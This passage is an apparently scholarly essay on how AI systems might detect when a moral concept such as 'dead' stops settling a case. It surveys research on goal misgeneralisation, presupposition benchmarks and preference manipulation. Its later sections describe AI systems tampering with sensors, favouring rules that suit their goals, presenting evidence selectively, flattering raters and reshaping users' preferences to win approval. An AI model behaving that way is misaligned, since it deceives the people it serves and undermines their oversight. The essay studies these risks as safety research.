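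In one test, every waterbird in the training photographs was on water and every landbird on land. The researchers scored each method on whichever combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks with ordinary training. Using labels to choose between those two networks raised the score only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same rule. With four labelled examples from the new conditions, DivDis did better than two other methods with 128. It reached 90.4% on tumour images from a hospital that wasn't in its training data, compared with 86.7% for the best rival. But on a task with celebrity faces it scored 55.0%, while a rival reached 81.1% when researchers could tune it for the worst-handled group.

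The first stage applies to moral concepts better than the second. Anyone can label a cow in the desert, so one label is enough to choose between the heads. In Vera's case, no label would settle the heads' disagreement, so the disagreement itself would be the useful result.

Similar problems arise for systems that pursue goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to illustrate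 how AI systems can acquire goals that their developers didn't intend.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but developers can do that only if they know which features that occur together in training might later occur separately. Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments more closely resembles a broken concept. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether colour or shape defined the goal, which the training had left open.

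In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a concept extrapolation algorithm on the original game. Their agent first explored 50 levels with misplaced coins, without reward. The algorithm compared these with the agent's training levels and produced two hypotheses about the goal: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another, a person looked at a picture representing each hypothesis and chose the right one.

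| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, sometimes jumping, at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Pursues the hypothesis a person chose | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident, so the agent had learned almost nothing about seeking it from ordinary training. The other two results are encouraging, but they come from one game, and they are hard for others to check because the algorithm is proprietary. The agent could also explore the changed levels before its test, which a hospital can't let a system do with a future technology.

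### Results from 2025 and 2026

Training could also search for cases where two goals call for different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can miss them. Suppose a mouse gets a reward between 0 and 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner of the maze in all but a fraction α of training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most α on average. If training stops once the mouse is within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, the mouse may never learn to look for the cheese.

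Their alternative uses an adversary, a program that picks levels with high "regret", where the mouse scores far below the best possible. A mouse that ignores the cheese will then meet many levels with the cheese elsewhere. The researchers proved that if training gets within ε of the best result against a perfect adversary, the mouse will score within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. In practice, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to separate the goals in two of their three games, and about 1% in the third. The strongest adversary worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, though it relied on knowing the best possible score for each level.

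A detector of broken concepts needs a search like this, which would look for cases like the ventilated patient before they arose. But training on the levels that the search finds assumes that the reward is reliable in them. That assumption holds in a game, which can always record whether the mouse got the cheese, but it fails for Vera because no one can say whether she is dead.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goal an agent learns when its training is consistent with several. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, some in one stage and some in two, and then tested them in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects. The researchers gave each object a single score based on some of the pairs, and correctly predicted which object an agent would usually choose in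 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences.

An agent can therefore behave consistently in cases that its training never settled, and this consistency is not evidence that the original goal covers those cases. The islanders who called the first aircraft they saw a bird were in the same position. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Such a model could help developers work out which candidate rule a system has adopted, though Brown and Young have shown this only in small mazes.

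Some candidate rules are easy to overlook because they concern the people who supply the labels. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), even labels that are always correct don't determine whether an agent learns to predict the correct label or the label its human engineer would give. Similarly, a medical system might learn a rule for "dead" or a rule for "what doctors here write on death certificates". Both rules fit the settled cases, but the second would give Vera a different status in a hospital with a different policy.

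A system that looks hard for disagreement may find too much. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) reports experiments with groups of models trained to disagree. When a misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly, the models became fully confident and contradicted one another on virtually all test examples. A detector built this way would raise an alarm about nearly everything. The same problem appears in Kripke's puzzle about addition, where a strange rule fits every past sum. So a system needs some standard for which rules are acceptable, and people have to supply at least part of it. For "dead", they might accept only rules that someone could seriously defend by citing a reason death matters.

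### Why novelty isn't enough

A simpler detector would flag any case that looks unlike the training data, but many such cases leave the concept intact. The first murder by drone would look unlike any earlier murder, though every reasonable rule for "murder" covers it. The detector would also miss cases that look familiar but break a concept. Vera looks like any sedated patient on a ventilator, and Ruth's signature on a consent form looks the same whether the stimulator is on or off.

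Novelty detectors are unreliable even at detecting novelty. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined the common kind that relies on a trained classifier. A program that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because it never had to learn what aeroplanes look like. The researchers tested 14 image models, with detectors set to accept 95% of ordinary images. Detectors that used the models' uncertainty still accepted, on average, more than 60% of images from outside the training categories. The models were also unusually uncertain about ordinary photographs that contained several objects, because more than one label was correct.

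Larger models reduced these errors only slowly. A method that measures uncertainty about a model's parameters did worse as ordinary training data increased, because that uncertainty shrank. The disagreement score could have the same problem. If a system gets its rules by training several models in the usual way, more data may make the models agree about Vera without providing better grounds for the agreement. The system needs to deliberately make the rules differ, as DivDis does.

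In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested novelty and uncertainty detection on CoinRun. Their agent could hand control to an expert whenever a detector flagged its situation as unusual. Getting help improved the agent's results, but the detectors that measured its uncertainty mostly called the expert at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Calling the expert at random moments worked better than these detectors and about as well as a standard anomaly detector. A hospital system with the same fault would raise the question of Vera's status only after the surgery was over.

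### Testing plans before acting

A detector that checks cases as they arrive has a further weakness when a system's own actions produce the cases. Franklin and colleagues point out that a value can splinter just because an agent's capabilities change. They give the example of a system that must reduce carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors. The readings track the gas until the system becomes able to tamper with the sensors.

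Suppose a hospital's planning system has the goal of preventing deaths and has learned only the circulation rule. It compares two plans that cost the same. The table uses invented numbers to show how many deaths each plan would prevent under each rule.

| Plan | Circulation rule | Whole-brain rule | Consciousness rule | Disagreement per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat infections earlier | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
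| Keep blood moving in 100 patients whose brains have stopped | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 bits |

The system would choose the second plan. Every patient in the hospital at that point may be a settled case, so a check on current patients would find nothing wrong. If the system instead applies all three rules to the patients it expects each plan to produce, it will find the disagreement before anyone buys a pump.

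Planning also makes such results more likely. A system that searches thousands of plans for the highest score under one rule will tend to find plans that score well only under that rule. Most changes in a hospital don't separate heartbeat from brain function, but a search for the easiest way to prevent "deaths" may favor plans that do.

The check works only if the system predicts heartbeat, breathing and brain function separately. Listing each patient as "alive" or "dead" would already involve applying a rule, which would hide the problem. The system must also keep its set of rules fixed while it compares plans. Otherwise a plan that persuaded everyone to accept the circulation rule would score zero, because it would remove the disagreement by changing the people who disagreed. Ruth's stimulator raises the same problem, since the treatment helps to produce the judgment in its favor.

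### Presuppositions that every rule shares

The score can't reveal a presupposition that all the rules share. Suppose a machine scans Anna, destroys her body and builds a single copy elsewhere. Circulation, brain function and consciousness have all stopped for good in the original body. Applied to that body, all three rules count Anna as dead, so the disagreement score is zero. Yet philosophers disagree about whether someone survives this process. Each rule presupposes that a person stays with one body. A fourth rule, under which people die only when nobody carries on their memories and character, would raise the score, but only someone who had already thought about copying would be likely to add it.

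*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows mathematically that if a misleading feature never varies in a way that distinguishes the training environments, it can be impossible to identify the right rule even with unlimited data. Experiments fit this result. DivDis needed unlabelled photographs that included the unusual combinations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' adversaries failed when no training level separated the goals, except for a version that could edit levels to create some that did.

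A system may also lack any representation of the feature that matters. To find out why their detectors had missed the misplaced coin, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the changed levels to decide when to call the expert. The program given the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal features called more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). The agent apparently had no internal representation of the coin, which it had never needed to get the reward.

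More varied cases can help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* predicts that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones. For moral concepts, this is a reason to collect settled cases from communities with different practices, such as those that treat rivers as legal persons. Such variety would not have been enough for "dead", however, because no community in 1900 had patients whose hearts beat for months without a working brain.

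A system could go further by listing the features that accompany a concept and imagining each one missing while the others remain. This might have identified the case of the ventilated patient decades early, since physiologists already knew that the heart has its own pacemaker. But 30 yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations, most of them impossible or unimportant, and the system can list only the features it represents. The CoinRun agent could have checked every combination available to it without finding the one with the coin in the middle of the level.

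## Whether language models notice, and what a system should do next

A language model has an advantage over the CoinRun agent because its training data includes much of what people have written about hearts, brains and ventilators. It therefore probably represents the features that matter to "dead". It is less clear whether the model would notice that a concept no longer determines an answer. Researchers have mostly tested whether models notice false assumptions in questions, which is a simpler task.

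### Questions that assume something false

The question "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" has no answer because no linguist invented it. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) found that unverifiable presuppositions could explain about 21% of the unanswerable questions in one widely used dataset. In the paper's user study, people preferred responses that explained the failed presupposition over those that existing systems gave.

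For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One person asked how power plants store current, which they don't do. Annotators compared each question with the most popular reply and found a false presupposition in about 25% of them. The best early model that had to find its own evidence scored 67.1 out of 100 at detecting these. People scored 70.9 on the same task, and 85.1 when they could read the popular reply. Another test set, (QA)², uses real search engine queries. According to *PreWoMe* (2023), it has 570 evaluation questions, half with false presuppositions.

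Medical questions are harder to check and more dangerous to get wrong. For *Cancer-Myth* (2025), Zhu, Chen and colleagues gathered 994 myths about cancer and had language models write patients' questions that took the myths for granted. In one, a relative asks how a man with colorectal cancer can manage socially, because he believes he will need a colostomy bag forever. Many such patients don't need a permanent bag. The researchers kept a question if the model that wrote it then answered it without correcting the myth, and cancer specialists approved 585 of these questions. No model they tested, including GPT-5, fully corrected the myth in more than 43% of them. Models probably do better on ordinary questions, since the researchers selected questions that models got wrong.

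*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether models that write out intermediate steps before answering handle presuppositions better. It put each of about 13,000 claims into five queries, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by roughly 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims, and 37% to 70% when the wording was most forceful.

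Models differ even more on BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. The model-ranking site Arena reports that the share of questions a model clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest and GPT-5.4 at 48%. More reasoning didn't reliably help, perhaps because training teaches reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive. But every question is nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The scoring also doesn't distinguish noticing a problem from refusing to answer. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the method, used a text search and found that about 6% of the responses in the lowest category had explicitly pointed out the nonsense.

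Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, so the scores may be out of date. But higher scores on the same tests wouldn't show whether a model can recognise a broken concept.

### Why these tests don't cover Vera

In these tests, somebody can look up the truth and correct the person who asked. A relative who asks whether Vera is dead may already know everything in her medical records, so there may be no mistake to correct. *Reverse Question Answering* (2024) sorts unanswerable questions into four groups: those with a false premise, no consensus on the answer, an undiscovered answer, or necessary information missing. Vera's case seems closest to "no consensus", but "dead" and "not dead" can't both be right, while the example in that group has several right answers. It asks for the one property that makes a mathematical object interesting to physicists, when the object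 has several.

Moral questions are also mostly missing from the data. The annotators for *CREPE* removed subjective questions, for example.

The most relevant existing result may come from Sathyanathan and colleagues, who tested models on some claims labeled "mixed", meaning neither simply true nor simply false. The correct response was to stay neutral, but no reasoning model did so on more than 17.5% of these claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed neutral on 18.5% with reasoning off and 5.0% with it on. Models that take sides this readily might also call Vera dead or alive without mentioning that the answer depends on the rule. This evidence is indirect because mixed claims are still about facts.

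Other tests measure whether models recognise ambiguity. *ASQA* (2022) starts from 6,790 ambiguous questions, and the task is to write one paragraph for each that covers its different readings. This skill is useful for explaining candidate rules. But someone who asks an ambiguous question usually has one reading in mind and can say which. Fred, who thought his two ants were one, couldn't have said which of them he meant by "Charley", and Vera's relatives may be equally unable to say which sense of "dead" they mean.

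Researchers could instead compare a model's answers with the spread of human moral judgment. If 60% of people call an act wrong, and a model calls it wrong in 60% of repeated trials, the model has matched public opinion. This doesn't show that it can tell why people disagree. The two sisters who disagreed about their father's feeding tube would also produce a split, although both knew what they meant by "alive".

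### A test with matched pairs

A direct test would use pairs of similar cases, with the concept intact in one and broken in the other. A model would have to flag only the broken case. The cases should be new, because a model could flag Vera's case just by repeating the published debate about brain death. For example:

- **Intact:** A prison hospital puts an inmate into suspended animation for two hours during heart surgery. Do those hours count towards his ten-year sentence?
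- **Broken:** A prison puts an inmate into suspended animation on his first day and wakes him ten years later, no older. Has he served his ten-year sentence?

Serving a sentence presupposes that time passes for the prisoner as it does for the public. Two hours of surgery make no practical difference, and people already count the nights a prisoner spends asleep. But ten years in suspended animation would protect the public as well as an ordinary sentence, while the prisoner would experience none of the confinement and lose none of his lifespan. People who disagree about what prison is for could know all this and still disagree about whether he has served his time.

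A panel would have to label the pairs, and it should include people who defend different rules. Its members could agree that reasonable rules conflict in the second case of a pair without agreeing on the answer. If they couldn't agree that the rules conflict, the researchers should drop the pair.

Let h be the share of broken cases that a model flags and f the share of intact cases that it flags. A simple score is h − f, which is 0 for a model that flags everything or nothing. A stricter score is the share of pairs, each with one broken and one intact case, in which the model gets both right. A model that flags cases at random with probability p gets both right in p(1 − p) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

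The test needs intact cases because methods that catch more false presuppositions also tend to reject more true ones, as Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. The table applies the h − f score to some published results. Zhu and colleagues scored whole questions, while Wang and colleagues gave the model individual presuppositions to check.

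| Method and test set | Flagged when false (h) | Flagged when sound (f) | h − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt tuned to catch false presuppositions, *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu and colleagues) | 80% | 41% | 39 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash without outside documents, *Cancer-Myth* (Wang and colleagues) | 93% | 67% | 26 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search, synthetic questions about general facts (Wang and colleagues) | 94% | 24% | 70 points |

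The sound questions from *Cancer-Myth* were unusually difficult because a language model had already judged that they contained false presuppositions, and doctors had overruled it. Models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary medical questions. But a matched-pair test should be difficult in the same way, because it is meant to show whether a model can tell apart cases that look alike.

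A correct flag wouldn't prove that the model had understood the problem, so the researchers should follow up. They could first add more facts, such as the inmate's full medical record. If the model then answers confidently, it had probably treated the case as one of missing information. The test should also include cases where a fact really is missing, such as the man in the crashed car. In those cases, the model should ask for the fact and answer once it has it.

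Next, the researchers could argue for one rule in one conversation and for the opposite rule in another. A model that agrees both times is probably just following the argument. Forceful wording affects how models respond to false claims, which suggests that this could be common. Panel members should read the arguments too, since a good one might show that they had mislabelled the case.

These exchanges should run for several turns. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi, 2026) tested five models on real patient-doctor conversations and found that their rates of wrong answers roughly tripled by the third turn. A model might therefore flag a case correctly at first but lose track of the problem when the user asks what to do.

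### From noticing to acting

A model can also notice a problem with a question and still answer it as asked. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 exchanges from a medical forum in which a doctor answered a different question from the one the patient asked. In an example based on such cases, a woman with diabetes asks how to remove a splinter from her red toe. She needs someone to examine the toe urgently, so instructions for removing the splinter could harm her even if they come with a warning.

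The researchers tested models on 100 of the questions. The table shows how often a model addressed a false assumption and how often it still answered as if the assumption were valid.

| Model | Addressed the assumption | Went along with it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| GPT-5, given a list of the false assumptions | 100% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, given a list of the false assumptions | 99% | 33% |

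A hospital system could similarly warn that Vera's status is disputed and then schedule surgery to remove her heart. The hospital therefore needs a separate safeguard, such as software that blocks the surgery until an authorised person responds to the warning.

Often the system should start by asking what the answer is for. If Vera's daughter wants to know whether Vera could ever wake up, the system can say no without deciding whether Vera is dead. But asking doesn't help when the purpose requires a verdict, as when a surgeon has to follow the dead donor rule.

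The system can also give the answer under each candidate rule. It could tell the daughter that Vera's brain has permanently stopped working, that her blood still circulates, and that American law counts her as dead. This information should come first in the response. Doctors reviewed ten responses in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption, and in three of them that part took up no more than 5% of the text. Listing the rules helps people decide, but a system that has to act can't follow all of them.

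Sometimes one act is acceptable under every rule. Keeping Vera on the ventilator until her family arrives uses a hospital bed for a few more hours, which even people who consider her dead can usually accept. They may not accept keeping her on it for six months, so this approach mostly gives people time to decide.

If no such act exists, the system should stop before doing anything irreversible and hand the decision to a person. But stopping isn't always neutral. If a system that manages brain stimulators stops when Ruth's wishes conflict, her stimulator stays at its current setting, so people need to decide in advance what happens while a question is open.

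### The cost of flagging too often

Frequent warnings can make a system less useful even when they catch real problems. Wang and colleagues examined 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13%. They used this figure to estimate how well each method would work in practice:

expected score = 0.13 × V_F + 0.87 × V_T

V_F is the method's average score, from 1 to 5, on questions with false presuppositions, and V_T is its average on the rest. Suppose a cautious method has a V_F of 4.5 and a V_T of 3.5, while a model that simply answers has a V_F of 2 and a V_T of 5. The cautious method's expected score is 3.63, and the simple one's is 4.61. These numbers are invented, but simply asking the model the question also gave the best expected score in the experiments.

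That calculation gives every error the same weight. An unnecessary correction may annoy someone, whereas a missed one could lead a cancer patient to give up on treatment. The 13% figure may also be too low for medicine, where patients often know little about their condition.

Broken moral concepts are presumably much rarer than false presuppositions. Suppose they affect one hospital decision in 1,000, and a detector flags 80% of the affected decisions and 41% of the rest. In 1,000 decisions it would raise about 410 alarms, of which fewer than one, on average, would be correct. Staff would soon learn to dismiss them. If the detector flagged only 1% of unaffected decisions, about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

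Whether 7% is good enough depends on what the system is about to do. If p is the probability that a flagged case really involves a broken concept, L is the harm of letting the system settle such a case alone, and c is the burden of asking a person, then asking is worthwhile when pL is greater than c. Even a small p justifies a short delay before removing a heart, while a system that is only choosing the wording of a letter can usually avoid the disputed word. A hospital could therefore keep the number of alarms manageable by having the system interrupt people only when the candidate rules disagree about an important action.

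### Who should settle the concept

A system that can detect a broken concept could know more physiology and law than any committee, but that knowledge would help it repair the concept only if there were an answer to find. When a question is indeterminate, choosing a rule means deciding whose interests and values should prevail.

Scale is also a problem, because a committee's choice affects one hospital or one state, whereas a single model could apply its choice in thousands of hospitals at once. This could override local arrangements such as New Jersey's religious exemption, perhaps before anyone noticed the model had made a choice. A system's goal may also bias its choice. The planning system whose goal was to prevent deaths scored best under the circulation rule, so it would have an incentive to favour that rule.

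Human committees have conflicts of interest too, and the attempt to revise the American law on death ended without agreement. Someone who believes in moral facts could add that a capable system might reason better than people about why death matters. If so, it should be able to give reasons that people can examine. Its view could be good evidence about which rule is best, but people would still need a way to check that evidence and reverse a bad decision.

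This is a good argument for letting the system propose repairs. It could search a country's laws for every use of "dead", work out what each new definition would change, and look for settled cases that a definition gets wrong. It could also test a definition's presuppositions. This might have shown that "permanent absence of brain function" could cover a donor whose brain was inactive only because of a drug.

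A system's proposals can mislead. Sathyanathan and colleagues examined 240 responses in which two reasoning models supported false claims, and found that the models had presented evidence selectively or misrepresented facts in 43% of them. A legislature using such a system should therefore ask for the strongest case against each proposal and let opponents check the evidence with their own experts and tools. People whom the public can hold responsible should make the final decision.

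### Approval from people the system has changed

Users' approval is not enough reason for a system to adopt a rule it has proposed if the system has also changed what they approve of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more.

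They represent Bob's outlook at time t as θ_t, which determines the value R that he gives to each of the system's actions, a_t. In simplified notation, a system that tries to satisfy him at every moment maximises:

Σ R_θt(a_t)

The first exposure is worth −100 to Bob as he was, and each later one is worth +100 to Bob as he has become. After n exposures, the total is 100(n − 2). This is positive for any period longer than two steps, so the best policy by this measure is then to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The system can do this without misreading his wishes, because he approves afterwards.

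Carroll and colleagues compare this measure with seven others and find a weakness in each.

| How the system judges its actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| By the person's view at each moment | It can gain by making the person easier to satisfy |
| By the person's final view | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| By the person's initial view | The person can't change their mind, and may end up miserable |
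| By the views the person would have had without the system | It can't help the person improve on those views, and may still influence them |
| By the view at each moment, without altering how the person's views develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| By the present view, looking only one step ahead | Some influence works in one step, and the system becomes less capable |
| By one view chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
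| By every view the person could come to hold, doing nothing that any of them ranks below inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

An example adapted from Derek Parfit shows the problem with the initial view most clearly. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write long after he wanted to stop.

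The last measure resembles choosing an act that is acceptable under every candidate rule, except that it requires agreement among a person's possible selves. It has the same limitation, because the more those selves disagree, the less the system can do. Somebody must also specify what counts as inaction, which the researchers admit is hard in practice.

The problem already affects model training. Developers train many language models on ratings that people give after reading the responses, and Carroll and colleagues compare this to judging by the final view. A model trained this way can get higher ratings by flattering the raters or sounding authoritative.

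Suppose a hospital's system favours the circulation rule. For a year, its reports describe patients like Vera as "still fighting" and mention every heartbeat. The hospital then surveys its staff, and most say such patients are alive. The survey accurately records what they think, but it is weak evidence for the rule, because the system would have produced similar approval for the whole-brain rule by describing the same patients as "bodies on support".

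Not all influence is objectionable, since teachers and therapists change people's views too. If the numbers in Bob's case described someone learning to love opera, few people would worry. Carroll and colleagues point out more generally that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems acceptable in one story and unacceptable in another. As with brain stimulation, it matters whether the system gave people a reason for their new view or produced it in some other way. A nurse who changed her mind after reading good arguments on both sides has a better claim to be heard on the rule than one who changed hers after reading only slanted reports for a year.

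The hospital could reduce the problem by asking staff and families for their views before it installs the system, and by consulting people at hospitals that don't use it. It could also record what the system told people about the disputed cases. But the hospital shouldn't automatically favor the earlier views, because people may have learned something since. Someone still has to judge which changes of view came from good reasons, and it shouldn't be the system whose influence is in question.
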